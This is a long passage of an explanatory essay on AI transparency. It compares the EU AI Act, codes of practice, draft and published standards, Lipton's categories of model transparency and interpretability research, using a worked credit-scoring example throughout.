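Suppose the language model often misreads handwritten payslips. The developer should disclose this limitation to the vendor in its documentation. Article 13 would then require the vendor to tell the bank, because the limitation is a known circumstance that affects the accuracy of the scores. The Act gives the vendor less freedom to omit the warning than ISO/IEC 12792 does. However, none of these duties requires anyone to tell the applicant that the software may have misread her income.

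The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. In the original timetable, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 13 (Art. 102 — 113)*, only the article on fines for the models' developers was delayed until August 2026. According to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, the 2026 amendments did not suspend or defer these duties.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, has a chapter on transparency that explains how to comply with the Act. Its main tool is a model documentation form, which marks each entry as intended for the AI Office, national authorities or companies that build on the model. Signatories agree to keep old versions of the documentation for ten years after the model's release and to answer further questions from companies that build on it, normally within 14 days. The code encourages them to consider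 publishing some of this information, but they don't have to.

The Commission and the AI Board judged this code adequate in August 2025, and developers can still rely on it. The 2026 amendments removed the Commission's power to give such codes general validity through a separate legal act. According to a recital in the Official Journal of the European Union, this was because codes have limited legal effect, so formal approval wasn't strictly necessary. The Commission now has to monitor the codes and publish its assessment of whether they are adequate.

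The two codes cover different kinds of transparency. The one for general-purpose models is mostly about documents that go to authorities and other companies, while the one on AI-generated content is about marks and labels for the people who see that content. A model developer could sign both and still disclose nothing that would help someone who was refused a loan.

### The draft standard for Article 13

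Testing whether an AI system is "sufficiently transparent" requires deciding what evidence would show it. prEN 18229-2, a draft European standard on transparency, is meant to settle this. *AI trustworthiness framework*, from StandICT.eu, an EU-funded project that supports standards experts, lists the standard's scope as terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance. The standard is mainly for organisations in any sector that put AI systems on the market or into service.

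The number is a trap for anyone who reads older documents, because the series has been rearranged more than once:

- In the plan recorded in ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229:2025*, from the Serbian standards body, part 1 covered logging, transparency and human oversight together.
- DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from the German standards body, gives the subject of part 2 as accuracy and robustness.
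- By March 2026, according to ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), transparency and human oversight shared part 3.
- Transparency is now part 2 on its own, between logging in part 1 and human oversight in part 3.

Parts 1 and 3 have reached public enquiry, when national bodies and others comment on a draft. Part 1 went to enquiry on 28 May 2026. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) shows that the German enquiry on part 3 ran until 7 October. Part 2 was still a draft when VDE described it in early November. Its definition and requirements are therefore not final, and a vendor that follows them gains no presumption of conformity.

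VDE takes its definition of transparency from ISO/IEC TR 29119-11, a software-testing report that defines it as the level of access to the algorithm and data. This fits Article 13 badly, because Article 13 is about whether users can understand the system. A vendor could give the bank its code and training data and still leave the loan officers with no idea what a score of 580 means. Under the VDE definition, that vendor would be more transparent than one that kept its code secret but explained the score well.

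Part 1 shows more clearly how the series turns the Act into requirements. In iTeh's *AI trustworthiness framework*, which reproduces much of the draft, traceability is the ability to trace an AI system and its history. A note narrows this for the Act's article on logs. The logs must allow a competent authority or the provider to verify that the system worked like the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The note doesn't mention applicants who want to reconstruct how they were refused.

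The draft also requires the provider to choose a level of traceability based on the possible harm. If any hazardous situation the provider identifies could cause irreversible harm, logs must be kept until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. Harm includes interference with fundamental rights, so a discriminatory loan refusal could count. The provider would have to decide whether the harm from a refusal is reversible. A later loan might undo it for some borrowers, but not for one who has already lost her house.

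A vendor will need all three parts to write its instructions for use, because Article 13 requires those instructions to cover logs and human oversight as well. Part 1 has its own clause on instructions. If the EU cites part 1 in its Official Journal before part 2, a vendor could gain the presumption of conformity for its logs but not for the rest of its instructions.

Bisconti and Galisai (2026) argue in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* that, to be testable, a transparency requirement has to produce something an assessor can read and check, such as a notice to users, a short public summary of the system or a log with specified fields. The paper also suggests that standards could require screens on which staff can inspect the key variables behind a decision, override the output and record their decision. For the bank, that might mean a display with the applicant's debts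 beside her score and a box for the loan officer's reasons. Piercosma Bisconti is also one of the two experts StandICT.eu lists for part 2.

Bisconti and Galisai argue that a standard for all sectors can specify methods and documents but can't set one acceptable error rate for medicine, policing and banking. Additional standards for each sector would have to set those rates. Without one for lending, part 2 might require the vendor to report how often its system underrates young borrowers but leave open whether 11% is too high. That is reasonable, since a disclosure standard shouldn't settle lending policy. Still, the paper is a proposal, and its checks are best at showing that a document exists and has the right fields. Article 13 also requires deployers to understand the document, and an assessor will have trouble establishing that without speaking to a loan officer.

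iTeh lists 30 May 2027 as the publication date for part 1, only six months before the rules for credit scoring apply. The legislators postponed those rules partly because standards were late, but the new date is fixed whether or not the standards are ready. The Commission also has to issue guidelines on Article 13, which could help vendors if part 2 is late but don't create a presumption of conformity.

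### Older and broader principles

In 2019, before the Commission had proposed the Act, the EU's expert group divided transparency into traceability, explainability and communication. Traceability meant documenting the data, labelling and algorithms behind a decision. Explainability covered the technical process and the human decisions around it. Communication meant that AI systems should not pass themselves off as human, and that users should learn about the systems' capabilities and limits. *DIN SPEC 91528:2026-08 Application-Oriented Transparency Requirements for AI Systems* (Meyer-Vitali, Martin Pena and colleagues, 2026), a German specification, still cites the group's guidelines as a source for the transparency requirement.

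The Act keeps most of the expert group's formula, spread across its articles on logs, instructions, notices and explanations. The exception is what the group called business model transparency, which would have organisations explain why they deployed a system and how far it shaped their decisions. Article 86 covers the system's role in a particular decision, but no article obliges the bank to tell the applicant why it uses software to judge loan applications. Under Article 27, the bank has to assess the system's effects on fundamental rights and send the results to a supervisory authority, but the applicant doesn't receive them.

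The OECD's transparency principle, adopted in 2019 and revised in 2024, calls on organisations to provide plain information about the data, factors and logic behind an AI system's output so that the people affected can understand it. This applies only "where feasible and useful", a phrase that a bank could cite to avoid explaining an opaque model. A separate clause, without that phrase, calls for information that enables people harmed by an output to challenge it. But governments adopted the principle as a recommendation, so people affected by an output can't enforce it.

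In its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (2023), the US standards institute NIST separates transparency from explainability and interpretability. Transparency concerns what happened in the system, explainability how it reached a decision, and interpretability why, in terms that mean something to the user. A full record of the applicant's inputs and score would therefore help with transparency even if nobody could explain the score. NIST's definition covers information available to people who interact with a system, whether or not they know it. That plausibly includes an applicant whose details a loan officer types in, whereas the Commission's reading of Article 50 excludes her. The framework also warns that a transparent system isn't necessarily accurate or fair.

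The Council of Europe's convention on AI, a treaty opened for signature in September 2024, binds the states that ratify it. Article 8 obliges them to ensure "adequate transparency and oversight requirements" suited to the context and risks, including ways to identify AI-generated content. The explanatory report describes transparency as openness and clarity in how organisations govern AI, with decision-making processes that the appropriate people can understand and access. This definition covers both the organisation and the system, while ISO/IEC 22989 defines transparency separately for each. An article on remedies calls for affected people to get enough information to contest decisions. States can choose how to apply these requirements to private companies, so the protection a bank's customer gets from the convention depends on national law. In the EU, the relevant law is mostly the AI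 Act, which the Commission treats as its means of implementing the convention.

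## Transparency of the model itself: simulatability, decomposability and algorithmic transparency

A vendor can meet Article 13 of the EU's AI Act and fill in every model-level heading of ISO/IEC 12792 even if nobody understands how its neural network works. Machine-learning researchers, however, often use "transparency" to mean that a person can understand how the trained model turns its inputs into an output. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) found that papers frequently called models interpretable without defining the word, and proposed more specific terms. Later surveys use these terms, though some define them differently.

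### The whole model, its parts and its training

Lipton calls a model transparent if a person understands how it works. The person may understand the whole model, its separate parts or the procedure that trained it.

A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters (the numbers it learned) and work through every calculation in "reasonable" time. Lipton admits that "reasonable" is subjective, but argues that the limits of human cognition confine the disagreement to several orders of magnitude. That is still a wide range, since a week is four orders of magnitude longer than a minute.

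Decomposability requires each input, parameter and calculation to have a meaning a person can state. In a medical decision tree, for example, one branching point might stand for all patients with a diastolic blood pressure over 150. A model with anonymous or heavily engineered inputs fails this test even if its formula is short.

Algorithmic transparency, in Lipton's sense, concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, researchers can prove that training will converge to a unique solution, even on datasets they haven't seen. Deep learning's training methods come with no guarantee that they will work on a new problem. The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard uses the phrase differently, to refer to published records of the tools that public bodies use.

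Lipton points out that people have none of these properties. If the bank replaced its software with an experienced loan officer, nobody could work through the calculations in the officer's brain, label their parts or prove anything about how the officer learned the job.

### A score worked out by hand

Suppose the vendor's model uses three details about each applicant:

Score = 620 + 3*a* − 2*d* − 40*m*

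Here *a* is the average age of the applicant's accounts in years, *d* is her debt ratio in percent, and *m* is the number of payments she has missed. The bank approves anyone who scores at least 600. This applicant's accounts are six years old on average, her debt ratio is 12%, and she has missed one payment:

620 + (3 × 6) − (2 × 12) − (40 × 1) = 574

The bank refuses her. Without the missed payment she would have scored 614 and got the loan.

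The model is simulatable because the whole calculation takes six steps of arithmetic. The applicant can also use it to work out what would raise her score. Paying off all her debts would raise it only to 598. If she also waited until her accounts were a year older, it would reach 601. A refusal letter that gave her debts as the reason would be accurate, because they lower her score by 24 points, but it could lead her to pay them off and still be refused.

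The model is also decomposable. Each year of account age adds three points, each percentage point of debt subtracts two, and each missed payment subtracts 40. The constant, 620, is the score of someone who has just opened a first account and has no debt or missed payments. The bank would therefore lend to someone with almost no credit history, which may well be a mistake that anyone who can read the formula can catch.

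A weight can be easy to state and still be misleading. In Lipton's example, the association between flu and vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency. If the credit-scoring vendor added late fees as a fourth input, training might divide the penalty between late fees and missed payments, and the 40 points might fall to 15 even though missed payments would be just as bad a sign as before.

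A reader can't tell from the formula alone whether the model is algorithmically transparent in Lipton's sense. If the vendor fitted the weights by linear regression to enough varied loans, a second run on the same loans would produce the same weights. If an employee chose the weights by hand, there is no training procedure to understand.

Lipton cites a technical report from the US credit scoring company FICO, which trained its models with logistic regression, a method that adds up weighted inputs to estimate a probability. FICO gave interpretability as a reason for the choice. The inputs included bands for the average age of accounts, the debt ratio and the number of late payments. Borrowers can manipulate some of these, for example by asking for higher credit limits while spending the same amount, which improves their debt ratio without making them better able to repay.

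### Explanations after the fact

Lipton contrasts transparency with post-hoc explanation, which draws useful information from a trained model without necessarily showing how it works. The explanation might be a sentence, a picture, a set of similar past cases or a simple approximation of the model around one case.

Suppose the vendor replaces the formula with a large neural network, which also gives the applicant a score of 574. An explanation tool could make small changes to her details, record how the score changes and fit a simple linear model to the results. LIME, a popular tool, works roughly this way. It might estimate that a missed payment lowers the score of people like her by about 35 points. Under the formula, a missed payment lowered everyone's score by exactly 40 points, but for the network 35 is only an estimate, and it could be far off for someone with older accounts. Lipton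 describes the same weakness in saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a model's output. Changing a single pixel can produce a very different map.

Other methods use a second model to write the explanation. In one project that Lipton describes, researchers trained the second model to reproduce explanations that human players had given. Its text could sound plausible but misdescribe what the first model had done. People also give plausible but misleading explanations. According to journalists and social scientists whom Lipton cites, colleges have attributed admissions decisions to virtues such as "leadership" when the real cause was racial or gender discrimination.

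Post-hoc explanations are still worth using for good reasons. They let a vendor keep an accurate model that nobody understands, and a doctor may find it helpful to see similar cases even if they reveal nothing about how the diagnosis model works. Human loan officers can give only post-hoc explanations, so a bank that accepts its staff's stated reasons can hardly reject all such explanations on principle.

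A refused applicant mainly needs an explanation she can challenge. Lipton suggests that such an explanation must make claims that could turn out to be false, and that there must be some way to change the decision if they are. "You missed a payment in March" meets the first condition, unlike "Your profile did not meet our criteria", because she could disprove it with a bank statement.

### From separate categories to a ladder

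*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2019), a survey of about 400 works, kept the three names but arranged them as levels, so that every simulatable model is also decomposable and every decomposable model is also algorithmically transparent. A small decision tree has all three properties. As it grows, it becomes too big for a person to simulate, but people can still explain its parts. When it grows further and its features become more complicated, it is only algorithmically transparent.

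A developer sometimes has to give up one of Lipton's categories of transparency to get another, so they aren't successive levels. For example, a linear model may need heavily engineered inputs to match the performance of a deep network that works on raw data. The developer then has to choose between the linear model, whose training people understand, and the deep network, whose inputs they understand.

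The scoring formula also shows that a model can be simulatable under Lipton's definition without being decomposable. Suppose the vendor, to protect its trade secrets, renames the three inputs *x*, *y* and *z* and gives the applicant her values without saying what they measure. She can still calculate 574, so the model is simulatable, but it is no longer decomposable because she can't tell what the inputs mean. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues rule this case out by requiring a simulatable model to have inputs that people can read. Their change is sensible, since a person can do the arithmetic without understanding the model, but it means two assessors can disagree about whether the same formula is simulatable.

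Barredo Arrieta and colleagues changed the definition of algorithmic transparency more. Their survey defines it as a user's ability to understand "the process followed by the model" when it produces an output from an input. This concerns how the finished model makes a prediction, whereas Lipton's definition concerns how the developer trained it. They then restate their definition in terms of a linear model's error surface, which is how the error varies with the parameters. The error surface relates to training, so their definition combines both meanings.

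Belle and Papantonis (2020), in *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning*, also apply algorithmic transparency to both prediction and training. They count *k*-nearest neighbours, which finds the past cases most similar to a new one and gives it the same classification, as algorithmically transparent because its prediction procedure is clear. But when they explain why neural networks fall short, they cite the difficulty of training. They number the levels of transparency from most to least transparent, with simulatability as the "first level" and algorithmic transparency as the "third level".

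A model can meet one meaning of algorithmic transparency and fail the other. A support vector machine is a classifier that separates two groups with the widest possible margin. Its standard training problem is convex, so training can't get stuck in a solution that is best only among its near neighbours. This gives it a good claim to algorithmic transparency in Lipton's sense, but Barredo Arrieta and colleagues mark it as failing all three categories. A very small neural network is the opposite case, because anyone can follow its predictions but nobody can guarantee that training will find the best version.

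Some recent work uses only the newer meaning. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, call a model algorithmically transparent if the mathematical process from input to output is "fully open and can be scrutinized". Taken literally, this definition would include a very large neural network with published parameters, since anyone could look up each multiplication. They presumably don't intend that, because they describe neural networks as black boxes, but their wording describes access to a calculation better than it describes understanding.

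### Three models compared

Researchers often classify a model's transparency by its type. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues say a linear model or decision tree can be simulatable, decomposable or only algorithmically transparent, depending on its complexity, but they classify every multi-layer neural network as none of the three. Lipton had argued earlier that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not interpretable just because of their type, since a large one can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

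Suppose the credit-scoring vendor is considering three models:

- a linear model with 3,000 inputs
- a full binary decision tree of depth 20, which asks 20 yes-or-no questions about each applicant and has 2<sup>20</sup> = 1,048,576 leaves, or possible endings
- a neural network with three inputs, four hidden units and one output, which has (3 × 4 + 4) + (4 + 1) = 21 parameters.

| | Linear model | Decision tree | Neural network |
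|---|---|---|---|
| Simulatability | No: about 6,000 steps | One prediction yes, whole tree no | Yes: about 36 steps |
| Decomposability | Yes, if each input has a plain meaning | Yes, if each question has a plain meaning | Doubtful, because the hidden units may mean nothing |
| Algorithmic transparency, as understanding the training | Yes, given suitable data | Depends on the training method | No |
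| Algorithmic transparency, as following input to output | Yes | Yes | Yes |

At ten seconds a step, a person would need about 17 hours to calculate one score with the linear model and six minutes with the neural network. The network is easier to simulate, but the applicant might only confirm her score of 574 this way, without learning why it was low. For example, one hidden unit could calculate 0.7*a* − 0.2*d* + 1.9*m* − 3 and replace any negative result with zero. That combination of account age, debts and missed payments has no obvious name, and the effect of one more missed payment depends on which hidden units are at zero.

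Whether the tree is simulatable depends on who needs to understand it. Lipton suggests that simulatability may have two subtypes, one based on the size of the model and the other on the work needed for a single prediction. The applicant only needs the 20 comparisons that led to her refusal, which she could check in a few minutes. A regulator looking for branches that treat young borrowers unfairly may need the whole tree, which would take 12 days to read at one leaf a second without breaks.

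If the vendor trains the linear model on fewer past loans than the model has inputs, infinitely many sets of weights fit the data equally well, and the vendor must add a condition, such as a penalty on large weights, to get a unique set. Common methods for decision trees choose one question at a time and can miss the best tree. Billa and colleagues include a newer method that provably finds an optimal tree when all the inputs are yes-or-no, but they limit its trees to a depth of six. The network's training usually starts from random parameters, so two runs can produce networks that give the applicant different scores. Even the best network isn't unique, because reordering its four hidden units gives 4! = 24 sets of parameters with identical results.

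Billa and colleagues assign one main category to each type of model. They label decision trees simulatable, but they limit ordinary trees to a depth of six, which allows at most 64 leaves. The label is reasonable for those trees but wouldn't be for the vendor's. They give the same label to symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data. Their formulas can include logarithms, exponentials and sines, so few applicants could work one out by hand.

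Researchers disagree about whether the vendor would lose accuracy by choosing a transparent model. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues accept a trade-off between performance and transparency, while Billa and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison by Kruschel and colleagues as strong evidence against it. Billa and colleagues' own benchmark covers 16 interpretable methods and 216 real datasets. Some methods were consistently better at predicting a quantity, such as a price, but no stable ranking emerged when the task was to choose between two classes, such as borrowers who will repay and borrowers who won't. Some methods also took up to a hundred times longer to train than simpler ones.

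The benchmark compares interpretable methods only with each other, so it can't show how much accuracy the vendor would lose by giving up a large neural network. It does suggest that the vendor should try several interpretable models on its own loans before concluding that none is good enough.

### Whether people can simulate models, and whether it helps

A bank might show loan officers its scoring formula, hoping they will understand it and catch its mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested such ideas in four experiments with 3,800 online participants, who estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a linear model.

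The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Some saw the model's weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom, while others saw only its predictions. The model used either two inputs (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, which made four groups, and a fifth group had no model. Everyone saw the same apartments, and the models' predictions were almost always the same, so any difference between the groups with a model came from how the researchers presented it.

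After ten practice apartments, participants who had been given a model went through 12 new apartments. For each one, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price. Those who saw the weights of the two-input model were best at guessing its predictions, but they followed the model no more closely than people who had the eight-input model as a black box (*p* = 0.5). On ordinary apartments the model was more accurate than the participants, so they would have done better to follow it.

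The researchers showed participants two unusual apartments last. One had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and both models priced it far too high because they gave bathrooms a large weight. Participants who could see that weight moved away from the model's prediction less than those who saw a black box (*p* = 0.003), although seeing the weight might have been expected to help them notice the problem.

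One apartment was invented, so it had no true price. The other was real, with one bedroom and two bathrooms. For the real apartment, the groups didn't differ significantly in how far they moved from the model's prediction, but in an unplanned analysis, people who saw the model's weights gave less accurate price estimates. People with no model gave more accurate estimates than people with one.

A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices a tenth as high, produced much the same results, so unfamiliarity with New York prices did not explain the first results.

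The other two experiments point to information overload. In the third, participants estimated all the prices themselves before they learned about the model, and those who saw the weights were then better at correcting its mistakes than in the earlier experiments. This comparison is weak because it is across separate experiments, and the third also had only three practice apartments. The fourth experiment is better evidence. Some participants saw a message pointing out that an apartment was unusual, and seeing the weights was essentially no longer a disadvantage for them, which suggests that the weights had distracted people from the apartment itself.

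The experiments tested online volunteers rather than loan officers, and two unusual apartments are weak evidence for a general rule about errors. An experienced officer might notice an unusual application at once, or might have stopped looking. Still, the bank could easily have officers record their own view before they see the score, and have the software flag unusual applications. The experiments support these precautions more than they support simply showing officers the formula.

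Newer studies are more careful about what a correct guess shows. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) examines how the correctness of an explanation affects people's ability to predict an AI's decisions (forward simulation). Participants can't rely on domain knowledge or visual intuition, so if they do better than chance, they have presumably learned something about the AI's rule. In the apartment experiments, by contrast, people could have guessed the model's prediction partly from what they knew about housing. The 2026 study also asks participants to state the rule in words, as an exploratory check on whether people who can predict a decision can also describe the reason for it.

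*Rules or Weights?* (2026) adds counterfactual simulation, in which people change an input to get a different prediction. For the loan applicant, forward simulation means calculating her score of 574, and counterfactual simulation means finding a change that would raise it above 600. She could calculate the score correctly but wrongly assume that paying off her debts would raise it enough. The study compares explanations based on decision rules with those based on weights, using datasets on wine and mushrooms.

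The weights in that study come from a surrogate, a simpler model that stands in for the AI. This limits what such a test can show about model-level transparency. If the bank gave the applicant a surrogate formula for a neural network, she might master the formula and still predict the wrong decision wherever the two differed.

Wording also affects what people understand. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues cite a study in which people estimated outcomes correctly 10% of the time when given probabilities and 46% of the time when given natural frequencies. The bank could therefore write "10 out of 80 borrowers like you missed payments" instead of "your probability of missing payments is 12.5%", even if the same simple formula is behind both sentences.

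### Large neural networks

No person can simulate a large neural network. A language model with 100 billion parameters performs roughly 200 billion operations to produce one token, which is a word or part of a word. A person doing one operation a second would need more than 6,000 years to do the same. Large networks also lack algorithmic transparency in Lipton's sense, because researchers can't prove in advance what a training run will produce.

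Decomposability is more promising because it can be partial. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025) proposes a way to record how much of a model people have explained. An analyst represents the model as a graph, divides it into parts, and writes a valid annotation for each part and for each way in which the parts combine. If the annotations cover the whole model, it is inherently explainable. A model that doesn't meet this condition may still be explainable in some other way.

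The 21-parameter network shows why both kinds of annotation matter. Its eight nodes are three inputs, four hidden units and an output. If an analyst can explain the inputs, the output and one hidden unit, five of the eight nodes have a meaning. Even if all eight did, the analyst would still have to explain how the hidden units combine into a score.

The paper also distinguishes a model that has a complete explanation from one whose explanation somebody has already written. A vendor could therefore call its network inherently explainable only if it had good grounds to believe that a complete explanation existed, and a regulator would reasonably ask to see that explanation.

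Research on circuits, the small parts of a network that carry out particular tasks, has achieved partial decomposability. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models in which most of the weights were zero, so each unit had few connections. They cut away everything a model didn't need for a given simple task, such as closing a quotation in code with the matching quotation mark. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar ability, and many of their parts corresponded to recognisable concepts. But the sparse models were less capable for their size, and the researchers struggled to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

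In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic replaced some components of a commercial language model with a more interpretable approximation and traced how the model reached particular answers. Their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even for those it captured only a small part of what the model was doing.

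Suppose the vendor uses a language model to read payslips. A circuit might show how the model finds the monthly income on a standard form, and an engineer could use it to look for errors. But it wouldn't show how the model handles a handwritten payslip, and it couldn't support a claim that the whole model is decomposable.

Researchers find it hard to test whether an explanation of a large network is right, because they usually have no correct answer to compare it with. *Pando* (2026) avoids this problem by fine-tuning language models to make decisions by a known rule. Each case has ten fields, such as a film's release year or a car's colour, and the rule is a random decision tree that uses at most four of them. Researchers can then check whether an interpretability method identifies the fields that the rule uses.

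A tree of depth four has 16 leaves, so a person who knew the planted rule could predict a well-trained model's decisions with four comparisons. That person still couldn't simulate the language model's computation. *Pando* doesn't assume that the model stores its rule as a tree, and the model might reach the same decisions differently. A person can therefore predict a model's behaviour without understanding its mechanism, and a short rule that matches every decision in a test may stop matching when the applicants change.

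The reasoning text that many current language models write before they answer is also an incomplete guide to how they reach the answer.

### The categories in ISO/IEC TS 6254

The international standards adopt only part of this vocabulary. ISO/IEC TS 6254 (2025), a technical specification on explainability, defines 30 terms, including simulatability but not decomposability or algorithmic transparency. Its chapter on inherently interpretable components has headings for "legible models", "meaningful models" and "models with explicit knowledge". Judging by their names, the first two seem close to simulatability and decomposability, but an assessor shouldn't treat them as synonyms.

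Under TS 6254, simulatability is people's ability to process the information they receive and "apply the corresponding criteria mentally to obtain the output". This is stricter than Lipton's definition in one respect, because the person has to do the work mentally. Many people could do the applicant's six-step sum in their heads, but few could manage the 36 steps of the small neural network. The definition is looser in another respect, because the information doesn't have to be the whole model. A short list of rules that describes a large network might qualify if people could use it to obtain the output.

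ISO/IEC's closest term to model-level transparency is "intrinsic interpretability", which means that a model's structure or content contains its criteria and decision process in an intelligible form. A note adds that access isn't enough and that millions of parameters are usually not intelligible. This definition is clearer than the one by Billa and colleagues, which could include any network with published parameters.

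TS 6254 also distinguishes two meanings of "black box". A closed box is one from which people can obtain only the outputs, while an opaque box lacks intrinsic interpretability. If the vendor kept the applicant's simple formula secret, its model would be a closed box but not an opaque one. If it gave an auditor all the parameters of a large neural network, the model would no longer be closed to the auditor but would still be opaque.

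A *rationale* identifies causes that affected the system's decision, while a *justification* is information sufficient to choose that decision, whether or not the system used it. ISO/IEC allows an explanation to express either. Suppose the applicant recently missed a payment and the bank has a written policy against lending to anyone who has, but the neural network refused her mainly because her accounts were too new. A refusal letter citing the policy would justify the decision without revealing its main cause.

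TS 6254 allows an explanation for an end user to prioritize comprehension and control over faithfulness to the system's inner workings. This can help the applicant, because the explanation can focus on her debts, which she can reduce, rather than the age of her accounts, which she can't change quickly. But it also lets the bank choose a convenient reason. A careful bank would state whether its letter contains a rationale or a justification, a distinction that TS 6254 makes easy to express.

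Despite this overlap with Lipton's work, ISO/IEC places these ideas under explainability, which it says does not include transparency. It reserves "transparency" for information about the system. Its definition follows ISO/IEC 22989 but replaces "made available" with "communicated", so a manual that nobody reads would probably no longer be enough to make a system transparent.

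## Where the definitions conflict

ISO/IEC documents differ on whether transparency requires information to reach anyone, and documents from different bodies differ on much more. Genovesi, Haimerl and colleagues mapped some of the differences by checking seven documents against 24 criteria.

### Seven documents compared

The documents were the AI Act, ISO/IEC 22989, IEEE 7000, the EU expert group's 2019 guidelines, an OECD framework for classifying AI systems, a German specification for describing how trustworthy a system is (VDE SPEC 90012), and a guideline from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS. The first criterion was whether a document defined transparency or a closely related concept. Three others concerned stages of a system's life cycle, 11 concerned kinds of information, and nine concerned audiences.

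The possible ratings were "yes", "no" and "unclear". If the raters of a document disagreed, at least five of the paper's seven authors, including those raters, had to take part in the final decision. They chose "unclear" if they couldn't fully agree or if a document only hinted at an idea. They report reaching a consensus on every entry, so the "unclear" ratings probably reflect vague documents more than disagreement among the raters.

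Of the 168 ratings, 115 were "yes", 28 were "no" and 25 were "unclear". Only five criteria got a "yes" for every document. All seven set requirements for both development and operation, cover training data, hold that transparency depends on the audience, and count users as an audience. They split on most other criteria, including these:

| Does the document distinctly... | Yes | Unclear | No |
|---|---|---|---|
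| define transparency or a close concept? | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| include explaining particular outputs? | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| include limits and failure modes? | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| include business interests? | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| address affected people who aren't users? | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| address testing or auditing bodies? | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| address regulators? | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| address companies that build new products on the system? | 1 | 2 | 4 |

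Genovesi and colleagues conclude that no two documents have fully compatible conceptions of transparency. Even the most similar pairs in their ratings differ on five criteria. The expert group's guidelines were central to the development of the AI Act, yet the two differ on six criteria. Of the two, only the guidelines call for organisations to disclose their business interests, and only the Act singles out regulators as an audience.

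The documents classify the loan applicant differently. Genovesi and colleagues describe a recruiter who uses AI to rate a job candidate's papers, and they class the candidate as an affected non-user. By that reasoning the loan applicant is also a non-user, but IEEE 7001 counts her as an end user. A bank that promised "transparency for users" could therefore owe her an explanation under IEEE 7001's definition but not under Genovesi and colleagues' definition.

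The definitions differ partly because most of the documents define transparency only implicitly, through the measures they propose, and partly because the documents have different purposes. IEEE 7000, the only one whose definition of transparency doesn't include explaining outputs, is a standard for designing any product, with or without AI.

The paper's ratings contain some errors. Its text describes the OECD framework as an exception on development and operation, but its table rates the framework "yes" for both. Under the study's rules, a document can address users as an audience only if it defines specific audiences, yet ISO/IEC 22989 and IEEE 7000 are rated "no" for defining audiences and "yes" for users. These errors don't undermine the main finding, but they make any single rating weak evidence.

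The study also leaves out the two standards most directly about transparency. It covers IEEE 7000 but not IEEE 7001, whose "why?" functions would surely have received a "yes" for explaining outputs. ISO/IEC 12792 was still a draft, and Genovesi and colleagues recommend analysing it in the same way. ISO/IEC has since published it as *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025).

### One technical file, several verdicts

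These ratings record whether a document covers a topic, not how much it requires. Two documents could both get a "yes" for limitations even if only one requires the vendor to describe the limitations correctly.

Suppose the vendor writes a 200-page technical file about the credit-scoring system and puts it on its customer portal. On page 143, the vendor reports that the system underrates 4% of reliable borrowers under 25, but the real rate is 9%. Four points determine whether the file makes the system transparent.

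| | Must the information arrive? | Must it be true? | Must it concern causes? | Who decides what is appropriate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989, for systems | No, availability is enough | Not stated | No | Not specified |
| ISO/IEC 12792, introduction | Yes, stakeholders receive it | Not stated | No | The organisation, after weighing costs and benefits |
| IEEE 7001 | Yes, in a form meaningful to the recipient | Yes | Yes | The standard sets the levels, and the designer chooses which to aim for |
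| AI Act, Article 13 | Yes, and deployers must be able to understand it | Yes | Only as far as deployers need to interpret the output | The law lists the contents, and the provider applies the conditions |

The file on the portal meets the definition of transparency in ISO/IEC 22989. If the vendor emails it to the bank, it also meets the one in the introduction to ISO/IEC 12792. It meets both even if the loan officers can't understand it, but in that case it doesn't meet the definitions in IEEE 7001 and Article 13. Prégent and Grinbaum list making information accessible and checking that users understand it as separate measures, and the bank could do the first without attempting the second.

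Loose paraphrases can obscure who must be able to interpret a system's output. *The SMART+ Framework for AI Systems* (2025) describes Article 13 of the EU AI Act as requiring enough transparency for "users" to interpret the output, but the Act's word is "deployers". When a bank uses an AI system to score credit applicants, the deployer is the bank. A reader who took "users" in IEEE 7001's sense would wrongly conclude that Article 13 entitles the applicant to an interpretable score.

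The figure on page 143 breaks the truth conditions in IEEE 7001 and Article 13, but neither ISO/IEC wording has such a condition.

A definition concerned with causes can lead to the opposite judgment. According to IEEE, the principle behind its standard is that people should always be able to understand why and how a system behaved as it did. The file describes the system in general, so the applicant can't learn from it why she scored 574. A two-line letter could explain that her debts lowered her score by 24 points and her missed payment lowered it by 40. The letter satisfies IEEE's definition much better than the file does, but it would do poorly under ISO/IEC 22989 because it contains nothing about the system's performance, limitations or data.

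None of the four points covers length. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022) uses the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of cooperative conversation as a test, which call for the right amount of information as well as truth, relevance and clarity. The paper warns that excessive information can distract from a developer's bad intentions. Article 13 requires instructions to be concise, but the other definitions in the table set no such limit. A vendor could hide the true 9% by printing it on page 143, where readers would be unlikely to see it.

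### Disclosure that leaves people no wiser

In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford (2018) object to an assumption behind most calls for transparency, that observing a system gives people the knowledge to govern it and hold someone accountable. They describe ten ways this assumption can fail.

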